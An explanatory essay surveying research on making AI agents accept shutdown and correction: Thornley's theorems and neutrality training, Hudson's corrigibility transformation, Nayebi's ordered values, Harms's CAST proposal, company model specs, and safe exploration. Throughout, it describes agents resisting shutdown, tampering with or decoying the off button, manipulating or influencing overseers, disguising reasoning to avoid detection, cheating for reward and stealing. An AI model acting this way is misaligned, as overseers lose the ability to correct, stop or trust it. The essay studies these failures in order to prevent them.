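This matters because the second theorem suggests that useful agents will usually care when they stop, if their preferences are complete. An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it either prefers one or ranks them exactly equal. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, and that prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. Suppose it ranks three facts in a short run exactly equal to two facts in a long one. It must then prefer four facts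 in a short run to two in a long one, and two in a long run to two in a short one. Each short run can tie with at most one long run, so at most six of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run are ties, and in the other 30 or more the agent has a preference about when it stops.

Tampering with the shutdown button uses time and resources, which might be enough to deter an agent. The third theorem shows that a more patient agent would give up more to avoid shutdown. For example, a useful fact-finding agent should prefer discovering 101 facts at the second step to discovering 50 at the first. If it is also indifferent between shutting down after the first step and running for a second step in which it discovers nothing, it would give up all 50 facts at the first step to avoid shutdown at the second.

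An agent needs fine-grained preferences and some patience to be useful, but both make it more likely to interfere with the shutdown button. If designers make shutdown more attractive to keep the agent from preventing a button press, they risk giving it a reason to cause one, and only an exact balance avoids both problems. Thorstad questions how far such theorems justify fears about real systems, but the theorems still help classify possible designs, since any agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one of their conditions.

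Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose giving an agent the goal of shutting itself down, so that it does useful work as a means to that end, as Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) summarise the idea in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. Such an agent has no reason to fight for survival. However, it may find it easier to frighten people into pressing the shutdown button than to do the work, a danger that Soares and colleagues identified. Goldstein and Robinson argue that designers can overcome this.

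Another option is to train the agent to dislike tampering, which violates the third condition listed above. Thornley doubts that this can provide much assurance. Such training may leave the agent other methods, such as building a decoy button, just as the penalty for deception that Soares and colleagues reject may. Nobody understands AI systems well enough to tell whether the agent has learned a general aversion or only a list of forbidden methods. Even a general aversion might be too weak if the agent found an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goal. Making the agent impatient would reduce what it was willing to sacrifice, but would also make the agent less useful. Utility indifference violates the first condition, because it makes the value of shutting down depend on the available alternatives. Thornley's own solution is to give up completeness.

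### Preferences only between runs of equal length

Thornley proposes training an agent to have preferences only between runs of the same length, where a run's length is the time before the agent shuts down. Among runs that end after ten steps, the server agent might prefer those in which it clears more space. It has no preference between a run of ten steps and a run of twenty, even if it clears far more space in one of them.

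"Preference" here describes behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Thornley compares this with a customer who picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream. The customer may also pick at random between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. No set of scores can represent this pattern, because pistachio would need the same score as two flavours whose scores differ. Adding raisins to the mint would make the customer always choose pistachio, but no change to the runs would make the agent prefer one length to another.

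Thornley addresses the worry that such an agent would resist shutdown at random, perhaps half the time. Thornley argues that a competent agent never treats a run length as impossible. An early shutdown may be 1 per cent likely if the agent resists and 99 per cent likely if it doesn't, but the same run lengths are possible in both cases, so the choice changes only their probabilities. Thornley expects that if the agent has no preference between some outcomes, it won't give anything up to change their probabilities. A customer who doesn't mind which flavour a spinning wheel lands on, for example, won't pay the seller a dollar to bias the spin. The agent would therefore never give anything up to make one run length more likely than another, a property that Thornley calls neutrality.

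He illustrates it with an agent that cares only about making paperclips, the standard example of a badly mistaken goal. In the example, resisting shutdown uses resources that would otherwise have made one paperclip.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of stopping after step 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Paperclips if it stops after step 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if it stops after step 2 | 3 | 2 |
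| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares resisting with allowing shutdown separately for each run length. Allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip at both lengths, so the neutral agent always allows it. The argument applies whenever resistance uses up something the agent could have spent on its goal, which Thornley thinks is almost always the case.

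Neutrality alone doesn't determine the agent's choice when one option is better in a short run and the other in a long run. With a few more conditions, Thornley derives a stronger property, "Neutrality+", under which the agent adds up an option's expected value for each run length and ignores how likely each length is. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now or $3 one step later, with a small chance of shutdown in between. Taking the $1 yields 1 in both the short and the long run, for a total of 2. Waiting yields 0 in the short run and 3 in the long run, for a total of 3, so the agent waits. Thornley compares the agent to a person who is certain that nothing they do affects their chance of dying at any moment, and who would therefore still invest for the future but not bother with self-preservation.

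Neutral agents might also be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 legally or steal $2. Stealing makes shutdown 99 per cent likely instead of 1 per cent, and if the agent keeps running, it earns a further $100. A neutral agent steals, because that leaves the user $1 richer whether or not the agent is shut down. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it so that theft counts against it. This works for harm that people can notice and undo, but it would have come too late for PocketOS.

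Neutral agents can also manage the news. Before a coin toss, such an agent may build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the coin lands heads. Thornley thinks this is unlikely to matter much, because the agent has no reason to resist once the coin has landed, so it has to commit itself in advance, which uses up resources. A neutral agent may also resist if it would take its survival after resisting as evidence that it is powerful. It may then expect to make so many paperclips in the longer run that neutrality no longer rules out resistance. Thornley expects it to put very little effort into resisting, because surviving with little effort would be even stronger evidence of power. This is plausible, but he does not prove it.

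### Training agents to be neutral

The training method gives an agent less reward for choosing the same run length repeatedly. The agent plays a series of rounds in the same small grid, collecting coins. In each round, it can press a button that delays its shutdown. For collecting coins worth c, it receives

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where m is the most it could have collected in a run of the length it chose, a is how often it has already chosen that length, i is the number of the current round, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Take λ = 0.9 and two possible lengths, and suppose the agent chose the short run in the first two rounds. In the third, the formula multiplies its reward by 0.9 for another short run and by about 1.11 for a long one. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't simply alternate. Its best policy is to choose each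 length with equal probability and then collect as many coins as it can.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) first tried the method on very simple agents in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. Cullen and colleagues point out that these agents learned to navigate only a single grid, which leaves open whether neutrality carries over to new situations. Cullen and colleagues therefore trained larger agents on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others, using the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and A2C. They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written multiple-choice versions of the task. Usefulness is the share of available coins an agent collects, given the run length it chose. Neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses between two lengths with equal probability and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

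| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, new reward | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.667 | 0.742 | 0 | 0.747 |
| A2C | 0.635 | 0.742 | 0 | 0.769 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.966 |

Cullen and colleagues were surprised that the neutral PPO and A2C agents were more useful, and suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely. The language model's test was easier because its questions differed from the training questions only in the coin values and the order of the answers.

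The usefulness scores are relative to run length, as Thorstad also notes, so they don't show how much an agent collects in total. In one example, an agent can reach a coin worth 2 without delaying shutdown, or a coin worth 4 if it presses the button first. A perfectly neutral agent collects 3 on average and an agent that always presses the button collects 4, but both score 1.000. Cullen and colleagues chose this measure because rewarding the total would teach the agent to prefer longer runs.

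Cullen and colleagues also gave the language model 100 scenarios in which it could influence a human overseer, which offered more expected reward but reduced human oversight. The ordinary model chose to influence the overseer 91 per cent of the time and the neutral model 47 per cent. Under the theory, a neutral agent would never do so, since the alternative gave more reward for any given run length. The neutral model's rate is close to chance, so it may have learned to choose at random between options that seemed to differ in run length, without learning to ignore the probability of each length. Cullen and colleagues leave a direct test of Neutrality+ to future work.

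### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson's method takes almost any goal and converts it into one that leads the agent to accept changes, including shutdown, that arrive through a designated channel. It has four steps:

1. The agent predicts how much total reward each available action would lead to under the original goal. This prediction becomes its immediate reward for choosing the action, and it cares about nothing later. It therefore gains nothing by keeping its goal for the future, but it still favours actions that protect the goal, because the predictions count their benefits.
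2. The agent gains the ability to refuse any update at no cost. It no longer has a reason to disable the channel or deceive anyone, since refusing achieves the same thing for free.
3. The designers score every action as if the agent were going to refuse updates, whether or not it does. This makes it indifferent between refusing and accepting.
4. They add a small bonus, δ, for accepting.

The resulting reward for taking an action in state s is

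R = Q(s, action while refusing updates) + δ if the agent accepts updates,

where Q is the predicted total reward under the original goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* illustrates this with an agent that has to reach a target in a grid. On the way, it crosses a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and it can take a detour to a button that disables such requests. With invented values and δ = 0.1, the scores might look like this:

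| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Detour to the button, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Detour to the button, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

The transformed agent takes the direct route and accepts shutdown. It has no reason to trigger a request, because it receives the bonus for being willing to accept one even if none arrives.

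Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and that, until the first update signal, the agent does as well on the original goal as before. The proof assumes that the original goal places no value on its own survival, and that changing the agent's goal without changing its actions does not affect the outside world. If the agent could block updates without losing any reward, blocking them would be as attractive as leaving them alone, so Hudson recommends ensuring that the agent loses at least a little reward by disrupting the update channel. The agent must also predict rewards for refusals it never carries out. In experiments, the transformation produced corrigible behaviour in grids where standard training did not. With language models, Hudson applied the idea only through the prompt, and the models became much less likely to disguise their written reasoning to avoid detection and shutdown.

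Hudson objects that Thornley's design can reduce performance and falls short of corrigibility, because the agent treats a tiny probability of surviving a shutdown command as if survival were guaranteed. If someone has already ordered a shutdown and a neutral agent has a one-in-a-million chance of running for another step, it would still pass up $1 now to wait for $3 later, since it ignores the odds. It might spend its remaining time preparing for later steps that it will almost certainly never reach.

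Thornley's 2025 paper contains a partial answer. Designers can scale the values for each run length so that the agent acts as if it assigned whatever probabilities they choose, including a very low probability of surviving a shutdown command. But training fixes this scaling in advance, while the actual probabilities change whenever someone issues a command, and it is not obvious how a fixed scaling could account for that.

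### Values in a strict order

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an agent five separate goals instead of combining them into one learned score: defer to the human, keep the off switch accessible, tell the truth, limit its side effects, and do its task. The weights put these in strict order, so no gain on a lower goal can make up for a loss on a higher one. For example, if the task can never be worth more than 10 points and disobeying an instruction loses 100, no success at the task can justify disobedience. This works only if the task reward has an upper limit.

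Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in a one-round off-switch game where the human and the agent may each see only part of the situation. Another theorem covers many steps and agents that create other agents. In that setting, the probability of a safety violation stays below a stated limit if the agent has learned each of the five scores to within a small average error and plans almost optimally. Thornley's doubts about teaching an agent what counts as tampering also apply to the assumption about average error, because a score can be accurate on average and still be wrong about a method of tampering that never came up in training.

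Nayebi also considers attackers who can modify the agent, and proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary modified agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved that no program can solve it for every program. An attacker could make an agent run some program and disobey only if the program stops, so a procedure that could always predict the disobedience would also solve the halting problem. Particular agents may still be easy to check, and Nayebi shows that it is computationally feasible to certify that an agent is safe over a limited number of steps.

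### Comparison with the 2015 conditions

The three designs that focus on shutdown or goal changes meet the five conditions to different degrees. The entries for utility indifference refer to the 2015 formula.

| Condition | Utility indifference | Equal-length preferences | Corrigibility transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuts down on command | Yes | Yes, if resisting uses up resources | Yes |
| Does not prevent the pressing | Fails when managing the news | Fails with some advance commitments | Yes, if prevention has a cost |
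| Does not cause the pressing | Fails when managing the news | Fails with some advance commitments | Yes |
| Creates only agents that obey | No | Exact copies obey, others may not | Needs an extension |
| Otherwise pursues its goal | As if nobody will press the button | As if it can't affect when it stops | As if it will refuse updates |

All three have the most difficulty with agents that create other agents. Thornley's practical defence is that copying itself is the easiest way for an agent to get help, and a copy of a neutral agent is also neutral. The agent would probably have to run a training process to produce a capable agent that isn't neutral, and people could watch for that. This is less reassuring when an agent can write an ordinary script that ignores the stop command. Nayebi's theorem covers agents that create other agents, if its assumptions about training hold.

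All three designs also have the agent pursue its goal as if shutdown either won't happen or is beyond its influence. That removes the incentive to resist, but it also gives the agent little reason to prepare for shutdown. A server agent moving a database, for example, should ideally keep the database in a state that lets the agent stop at any moment. Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt address this in their 2023 definition of "shutdown instructability". *Corrigibility Transformation* summarises the definition as requiring the agent to shut down when asked, keep the human well enough informed to ask when shutdown would be beneficial, and ensure that shutting down does no harm. Hudson suggests putting the last two requirements into the original goal before transforming it. It is unclear how well this would work for the no-harm requirement, since the transformed agent scores its actions as if it were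 going to refuse the shutdown.

The five conditions in the table also don't require the agent to keep the human informed, because they concern only the button. An agent could meet all five and still mislead its owner about the files it had lost, as long as doing so helped with its task and didn't affect whether anyone pressed the button. Thornley deliberately limits his proposal to shutdown. Nayebi ranks truthfulness above the task, so the agent can't sacrifice truthfulness for a better result.

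## The view that staying correctable should be the agent's main aim

The designs in the previous section start with an agent that has some other goal, such as clearing space on a server, and then try to remove its reasons for resisting shutdown. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes removing the other goal instead. He first set out this strategy, which he calls "corrigibility as singular target" (CAST), in a series of essays in 2024. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes AI models whose one overriding aim is to keep a designated overseer able to guide, correct and control them. Under this design, the server agent would still clear the disk, but only because its owner had told it to.

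### Why one aim might be enough

Harms thinks that obedience, openness, restraint and acceptance of shutdown all come from a single disposition. On his definition, a corrigible agent reliably acts so that its overseer can freely fix flaws in how it is built, what it thinks and what it does, and it tries not to create problems that the overseer didn't foresee. Acceptance of shutdown follows because an owner who can't stop the agent can't fix it. Openness follows because nobody can correct a mistake they don't know about, so a corrigible server agent would report that it had deleted a folder by mistake. Restraint follows because some effects can't be fixed afterwards. *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* (2024), a review of the essays, says that a preference for local scope also follows from this disposition. A user may prefer that people in another country not die of malaria, but the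 agent should be slow to conclude that the user wants it to act on that preference.

Obedience is harder to derive from this aim. Potham and Harms imagine an agent that has been ordered to draw cats. Cat pictures don't affect the overseer's power to correct the agent, but the agent still obeys, because orders are one of the means by which the overseer corrects it, and ignoring even one would weaken them. It checks for harmful side effects, starts drawing, and mentions that it will probably use up some of the art supplies.

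Potham and Harms wrote a set of short stories to teach language models about corrigibility. Each ends with a verdict on whether the agent is "anapartistic", a word they use because models associate "corrigibility" with ethical reasoning and with balancing the concerns of several parties. In one story, the agent finds the refrigerator door open. If it closes the door and the overseer wanted it open, the overseer can open it again. If it leaves the door open and this was a mistake, the food spoils. The agent closes the door and tells the overseer, because doing nothing would be harder to correct. An agent managing a server could reason in the same way when the disk is about to fill up, and move some files to spare storage and report it. In another story, an agent told to throw away all the food in the pantry gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. Potham and Harms count this as a failure because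 the agent followed its own idea of a good result instead of the instruction.

If these behaviours have a common source, training may be easier. Thornley worried that an agent trained not to tamper with its shutdown button might learn only a list of forbidden methods. An agent that had learned what tampering does to its overseer could recognise a method that never came up in training. The stories make a common source plausible, but a trained model might still learn several separate habits that are usually compatible. The behaviours can also conflict, as obedience and restraint do when an owner tells the agent to delete the old files at once and ask no questions. Harms's definition doesn't specify how much the agent may check before its caution becomes disobedience.

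### From roughly corrigible to more so

Training is unlikely to make an agent perfectly corrigible, but Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, argued in a 2017 essay that it might not have to. If an agent is roughly corrigible and its overseer wants it to be more so, it would help the overseer find and correct its flaws, including the ways it falls short of full corrigibility. Each correction would make the agent more helpful, so the next flaw would be easier to find. Christiano compares this to a broad basin of attraction, in which agents that start out roughly corrigible move towards full corrigibility. Designers would only have to get the agent into that basin. An agent that has slightly wrong values and is not corrigible has no such tendency, because it has a reason to resist correction.

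Potham and Harms hypothesize that a model trained for pure corrigibility might make itself better at empowering its overseer, because doing so would serve its aim.

The argument works only if the agent still cooperates with correction despite its flaws. Suppose the server agent leaves log files out of its reports because it underestimates how much the owner cares about them. The owner notices and complains, and the agent changes its reports. But if the agent is instead slightly too attached to finishing jobs, it may describe risky deletions as routine. The owner then has less reason to look closely, and the flaw goes uncorrected. An agent can also be eager to accept correction but wrong about who its overseer is, so it may treat the real owner's correction as an intrusion.

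Some invented arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Suppose an agent with f flaws reveals a fraction 1 − f/100 of them in each round of training, so that a more flawed agent hides or misses more. People fix every flaw it reveals, and the retraining adds n new ones. The number of flaws after one round is then

f²/100 + n.

If n is 9, an agent that starts with 50 flaws has 34 after one round and about 21 after two, and it eventually settles at 10, so it never becomes perfect. The edge of the basin is at 90 flaws, so an agent that starts with 95 has about 99 after one round and about 108 after two, and keeps getting worse. If n is 30, there is no basin, and the agent gets worse wherever it starts. Whether real agents have a basin, and how wide it is, depends on how quickly their openness declines as their flaws increase and on how much damage retraining does. Only experiments can determine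 either.

Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, report that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that penalising models for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. A correction that teaches an agent to hide its flaws pushes it out of the basin. Developers train these models for many purposes at once, so the evidence bears more on how hard it is to get an agent into the basin than on what would happen to one already inside.

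### Why Harms leaves other goals out

*0. CAST*, Harms's overview of his essays, warns that training an agent to be corrigible as one desirable property among many is likely a bad idea. If an agent also wants to cure cancer, that goal gives it reasons to resist correction, and its corrigibility has to outweigh them in every situation. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Harms in October 2025, Harms also expects that any preferences about the world, even ones people agree with, would become distorted as an AI system repeatedly improved itself, and could eventually lead it to attempt a takeover.

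An agent whose only goal is to stay correctable has much less to protect. Potham and Harms argue that it would preserve itself only to remain useful to its overseer, so a shutdown command would remove its reason to keep running. It would also acquire resources only when the overseer told it to. Nayebi's design keeps the task as the agent's lowest-ranked goal, whereas CAST treats the task only as an instruction.

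Potham and Harms propose a test of whether such an agent could still be useful. They would train a model for corrigibility alone, and its overseer would then instruct it to be helpful, harmless and honest when answering the public's technical questions. Later, the overseer would give it a conflicting instruction. The model should follow the first instruction well and drop it when the second arrives. They also describe how a corrigible model might respond to a request to maximise a company's profits. It would ask about the timeframe, the acceptable methods and whether it should point out harm to others. It would also make sure that the overseer could change or stop the project at any time.

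The drawback is that an agent that passed all of Potham and Harms's tests would have no morality of its own, so its behavior would be only as ethical as its instructions. In another of the stories, the overseer orders a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, and the agent refuses and offers accurate history instead. Potham and Harms count the refusal as a failure because the agent is pursuing something other than the overseer's power to correct it.

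### Measuring empowerment

Harms has to define power to make the aim precise. Roughly, people have power over something if they get what they want because they want it and act on it. One test is whether the result would change to match if they wanted something else. The owner has power over the files if the server agent follows instructions, because the files would survive if the owner wanted to keep them. But if the agent always deletes old files, the owner has no power over them, even if the owner happens to want them deleted.

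An agent could meet this definition by manipulating the owner. If it persuades the owner to want the files deleted and then deletes them, the owner gets what they want. Harms therefore specifies that the overseer must be able to fix flaws "freely", and regards manipulation as one of the central problems in measuring corrigibility.

*Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* describes his formal version as the product of empowerment and low impact. An agent that never disturbs anything therefore scores zero if it leaves its overseer powerless. However, a gain in one factor can make up for a loss in the other. Suppose, with invented scores between 0 and 1, that a cautious plan scores 0.4 for empowerment and 0.9 for low impact, while a drastic plan scores 0.8 and 0.5. The products are 0.36 and 0.40, so an agent maximising the product would choose the drastic plan.

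Harms himself called this version "faux" corrigibility. He thinks the right concept is hard to capture exactly in mathematics, and that an explicit measure tends to keep people from noticing similar but better concepts. Even before any equations are written, it is unclear what counts as fixing a flaw, as a consequence of an action, or as the overseer. He uses the mathematics mainly to find where the concept fails, and would rather convey the concept to a model through examples. It is therefore a little surprising that Potham and Harms include reinforcement learning on a formal measure of corrigibility among their proposed training methods, since a model trained that way would learn to score well on the measure even where the measure is wrong.

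### The shortage of experiments

Potham and Harms propose a research programme but report no results. They want to train models ranging from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, to see whether corrigibility persists as models grow. When Wiblin interviewed Harms, no benchmark, training run or paper had tested the idea in practice.

Harms, who now runs a fund for corrigibility research, announces awards to about two dozen researchers in *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (2026), but does not consider any of the past year's publications a huge leap in understanding. He names Hudson's corrigibility transformation as perhaps the clearest advance. That method keeps the agent's existing goal, so its success does not test corrigibility as the only goal.

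Researchers could directly test the two claims the proposal depends on. They could train a model on examples of obedience and acceptance of shutdown, then see whether it also reports its mistakes without being asked. If it did, that would suggest it had learned a single disposition. They could also plant a flaw in a roughly corrigible model and see whether it helps them find it. Harms has complained that many applicants to his fund wanted only to show that current models can behave incorrigibly, which he thinks is easy and not very interesting.

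### When the overseer is missing

In his 2024 essays, Harms considered what an agent whose only aim is to serve an overseer should do if the overseer dies or is missing for a long time without explanation. He said the agent should finish any order it was already carrying out, leave a note explaining the situation, and shut down. If the overseer had named a successor, the agent would accept correction from that person instead.

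In *Should Corrigibility Edge Cases Provoke Shutdown?*, published in November, Harms (2026) abandons this answer. He now thinks the agent should stop acting on the world but remain able to listen and think. If it is mistaken about the overseer's death, people can correct it more easily while it can still hear them. He applies the same reasoning to an agent that is switched on for the first time and believes its makers have left something essential unspecified, such as who its overseer is.

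Suppose the server's owner has not replied for three weeks, and then a stranger writes claiming to have inherited the company. If the agent has shut down, it can't explain the half-finished database move to anyone, and whoever restarts it may not know the move was under way. An agent that is still listening can answer questions and hand over the work once someone has proved their authority. Shutdown may also be hard to reverse, so a corrigible agent has a reason to avoid it when nobody has asked for it.

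On the other hand, nobody can persuade an agent to do anything while it is off. A listening agent has to judge without an overseer's help whether the stranger is telling the truth, and an impostor can keep trying to fool it. It also continues to think unsupervised, so its passivity depends on its training having worked.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 5 per cent chance that the agent is wrong about the owner's death, and that being switched off in that case would lose 20 points. Listening then gains 1 point on average. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a listening agent will do something that loses 10,000 points, the average loss from that risk is 10 points, so shutdown is much better. Shutdown would lose even less if a returning owner could restart the agent by pressing a button. Harms's new answer is therefore most convincing for an agent that is already known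 to be corrigible or would be hard to restart. His old answer looks safer for an agent that is only roughly corrigible.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

According to Wiblin, no AI company is working on Harms's strategy. Anthropic and OpenAI do publish documents describing how their models should behave, and both cover correction, shutdown, and when a model should stop and ask.

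In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic prioritizes what it calls broad safety over ethics and helpfulness. Broad safety mainly means not undermining legitimate human oversight of AI. Claude may disagree with Anthropic, object through legitimate channels, and refuse tasks it considers sufficiently unethical, but it must not lie, sabotage its work, copy itself elsewhere, or otherwise resist retraining or shutdown.

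Anthropic also wants Claude to have good values of its own, but it does not want Claude's acceptance of correction to depend on them, because training may have got them wrong without anyone noticing. It accepts that this will sometimes prevent Claude from doing the right thing. The constitution also considers a model that cares only about conforming to some outside source, which is close to what Harms proposes. Anthropic sees advantages in this but rejects it, partly because such a model would have no ethical grounding if it ever stopped conforming. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen it or otherwise taken over its normal chain of oversight, Anthropic says it should withdraw its help and become passive, but still not resist shutdown. This resembles Harms's new answer for such cases.

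The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives the model's own values a smaller role. It sets a chain of command from OpenAI's rules through developers to users, and allows the model to pursue only goals that follow from their instructions. The model must not adopt self-preservation, avoiding shutdown or gathering resources as goals in themselves, or appoint itself an enforcer of morality. This is closer to Harms's reasoning, since a model with no goals of its own would have nothing to protect from shutdown. Harms thinks OpenAI is arguably keener than Anthropic on deferential, tool-like AI. But some of OpenAI's rules apply whatever a user or developer says, so the model does not simply serve whoever is instructing it. Both companies' documents describe intended behaviour, which training may not produce.

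### Who controls a correctable AI

A fully correctable AI gives great power to whoever controls it. Someone who wants to seize a country has so far needed soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse, but a perfectly corrigible machine would obey. Critics of Harms's proposal add that elections and other democratic checks work too slowly to stop a leader who could suddenly order a fully automated military to take over critical infrastructure. One critic argues that, until people solve this problem, publishing a solution to corrigibility would make a good future only modestly more likely but suffering on an enormous scale much more likely.

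Harms accepts much of this. He has called his own agenda "extremely dangerous", and he thinks slowing AI development would be much wiser. But he thinks people misusing power is an easier problem than misaligned AI, because societies already know some ways to limit it. He also guesses that being ruled by a bad person would be better than being wiped out by an unfriendly AI, since most people are not sadists.

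Harms suggests that overseers could be required to submit commands in writing and wait 24 hours, so that a governing body could block unsafe ones. The overseer could also be a group. In one of his scenarios, an international council of 14 people must agree unanimously before the AI accepts a correction, but any one of them can shut it down. The council soon deadlocks on almost everything, though its members agree on projects such as curing cancer. Harms presents this as a rough sketch with gaps.

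Such rules would make misuse harder as long as people obeyed them. But someone who controlled the computers could retrain the AI to answer to them alone, and a corrigible AI that took the retraining for a legitimate correction would help. Potham and Harms also suggest technical limits that would block certain harmful actions whatever the overseer ordered. If the agent valued these limits, it would have a reason to resist an overseer who wanted to remove them. In a pure version of CAST, the limits would therefore have to be outside the agent, for instance in a separate program that checks its actions.

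Anthropic instead puts a limit of this kind inside the model. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should refuse to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Claude could refuse an order to take part in a coup, as a soldier might. But Claude is also supposed not to resist retraining, so someone who had already gained control of its training could remove the refusal.

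## The view that an agent should explore only with limits and outside help

The designs described so far deal with an agent whose goal may be wrong. Researchers who study safe exploration start instead with an agent that doesn't fully know its environment. They would let it act freely only within preset limits, or have it ask for help when it encounters an unfamiliar situation.

### Why learning theory assumes that mistakes can be undone

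Many learning algorithms come with a proof that the agent's average reward will approach that of the best policy. The agent has to explore to achieve this, and some of what it tries will go badly, so the proof works only if later successes can make up for early failures. Researchers usually ensure this by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning that a suitable policy can take the agent from any state to any other. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an ergodic environment contains no real danger, because the agent can recover from every mistake.

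*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes other assumptions with the same effect. Some researchers assume the agent returns to its starting point at regular intervals. Others compare the agent at each step with a good policy starting from the agent's current state, so earlier disasters no longer count.

Plaut and colleagues use an example they call "Heaven or Hell" to show what goes wrong without such assumptions. The agent chooses between two actions. One leads to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell), and the agent has no way to tell in advance which is which. If the rewards are 1 and 0 per step, an agent that picks at random has an expected regret of about half a point per step for as long as it runs. It can't learn to do better, because its first choice is irreversible. But if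 the comparison policy starts from the agent's current state, an agent in Hell has no regret, since every action there is equally bad.

### Why a guarantee of optimality leads to destruction

Cohen and colleagues examine a guarantee called asymptotic optimality. It allows the agent any number of mistakes, and requires only that the agent eventually does as well as any policy could from its current position, in every environment that a computer could simulate. They prove that, under one further assumption, an agent with this guarantee is eventually destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

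Suppose the server agent has four commands for freeing space. Three are harmless. The fourth destroys the server one time in ten and otherwise does nothing. After 20 uneventful attempts, the agent has good evidence that the fourth command is useless. But a computer could simulate a server that has behaved identically so far and on which the 21st attempt unlocks the highest possible reward forever. The guarantee covers that server too, and an agent that never made the 21st attempt would miss the reward there, so the agent has to try again. The same reasoning then applies to the 22nd attempt. The chance that the real server survives 50 attempts is about 0.5 per cent, and it keeps falling towards zero with more attempts.

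The theorem covers any event, including the agent's destruction. The event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that after some point the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to cause it. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that can no longer cause its own destruction incapacitated, because a capable agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability before that became true. They also assume "No Heaven", meaning that the agent can't collect almost the maximum reward forever. If it could, it would have no reason to look for something better.

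An agent can avoid this fate if its designers give up the guarantee. In another example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A doubtful action gives nothing until an unknown date and 1 from then on, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the date never comes. An agent that maximises expected reward, with later rewards discounted by 10 per cent per step, should try the doubtful action at the start, because trying is worth about 0.59. If it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the date never comes rises to 102 in 103. Another attempt is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent never tries again and would not find out if the date was step 150. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never find out.

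The theorem shows that a cleverer way of exploring cannot remove the danger and keep the guarantee for every computable environment. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the field needs a weaker goal and that researchers should define it precisely. The theorem does not establish how long destruction takes, and no company sells an agent with such a guarantee.

### Limits set in advance

The most common way to limit exploration is to give the agent a cost function alongside its reward function. The agent then has to solve a constrained decision problem:

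maximise V(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

Here V(π) is the total reward the agent expects under policy π, C(π) is the total cost it expects, and d is a budget. On the server, the reward might be the space cleared in a week, the cost might be the number of needed files lost, and the budget might be 25 files. The designer no longer has to decide how many gigabytes a lost file is worth.

A limit on expected cost still permits a rare disaster. A policy that loses no files in 999 weeks out of 1,000 and 20,000 files in the remaining week has an expected cost of 20 files a week, which is within the budget. Researchers have also studied stricter limits, such as a limit on the cost of every step, but most experiments limit the average cost.

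The other problem is that the agent often has to cause damage to learn what causes it. Many methods penalize damage, raising the penalty when the agent exceeds a set limit and lowering it when the agent is within the limit. Because the penalty rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit, an agent trained this way may lose a great many files before it ends up with a safe policy.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared seven popular methods on eight simulated robot tasks, such as reaching a goal without hitting obstacles. Each agent trained for 500 million steps. The main results count a policy as safe if its average cost after training is below 25, and report violations during training separately. No method was best on every task, and learning safe behaviour from camera images remains largely unsolved.

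A shield limits individual actions instead of totals. It is a separate program that checks each action the agent proposes and blocks any on a list. The helicopter override mentioned earlier works in much the same way. A shield applies from the first step of training, so the agent doesn't have to cause a listed disaster to learn about it. But it protects only against what its designers thought of, and it has to recognise a dangerous action in every form. A shield that checked only the wording of commands might have let GPT-5.6 wipe the user's home directory, since the damage depended on the value of a variable.

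A person can also block risky actions. Cohen and colleagues would prefer this to their own design if the person could recognise every risky action in time, because the agent would be free to work except when blocked. They doubt that people can do this in complex environments. A destructive sequence of commands may be so long and strange that an administrator would never type it and might not understand what it did when reading it.

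### Staying within the limit while learning

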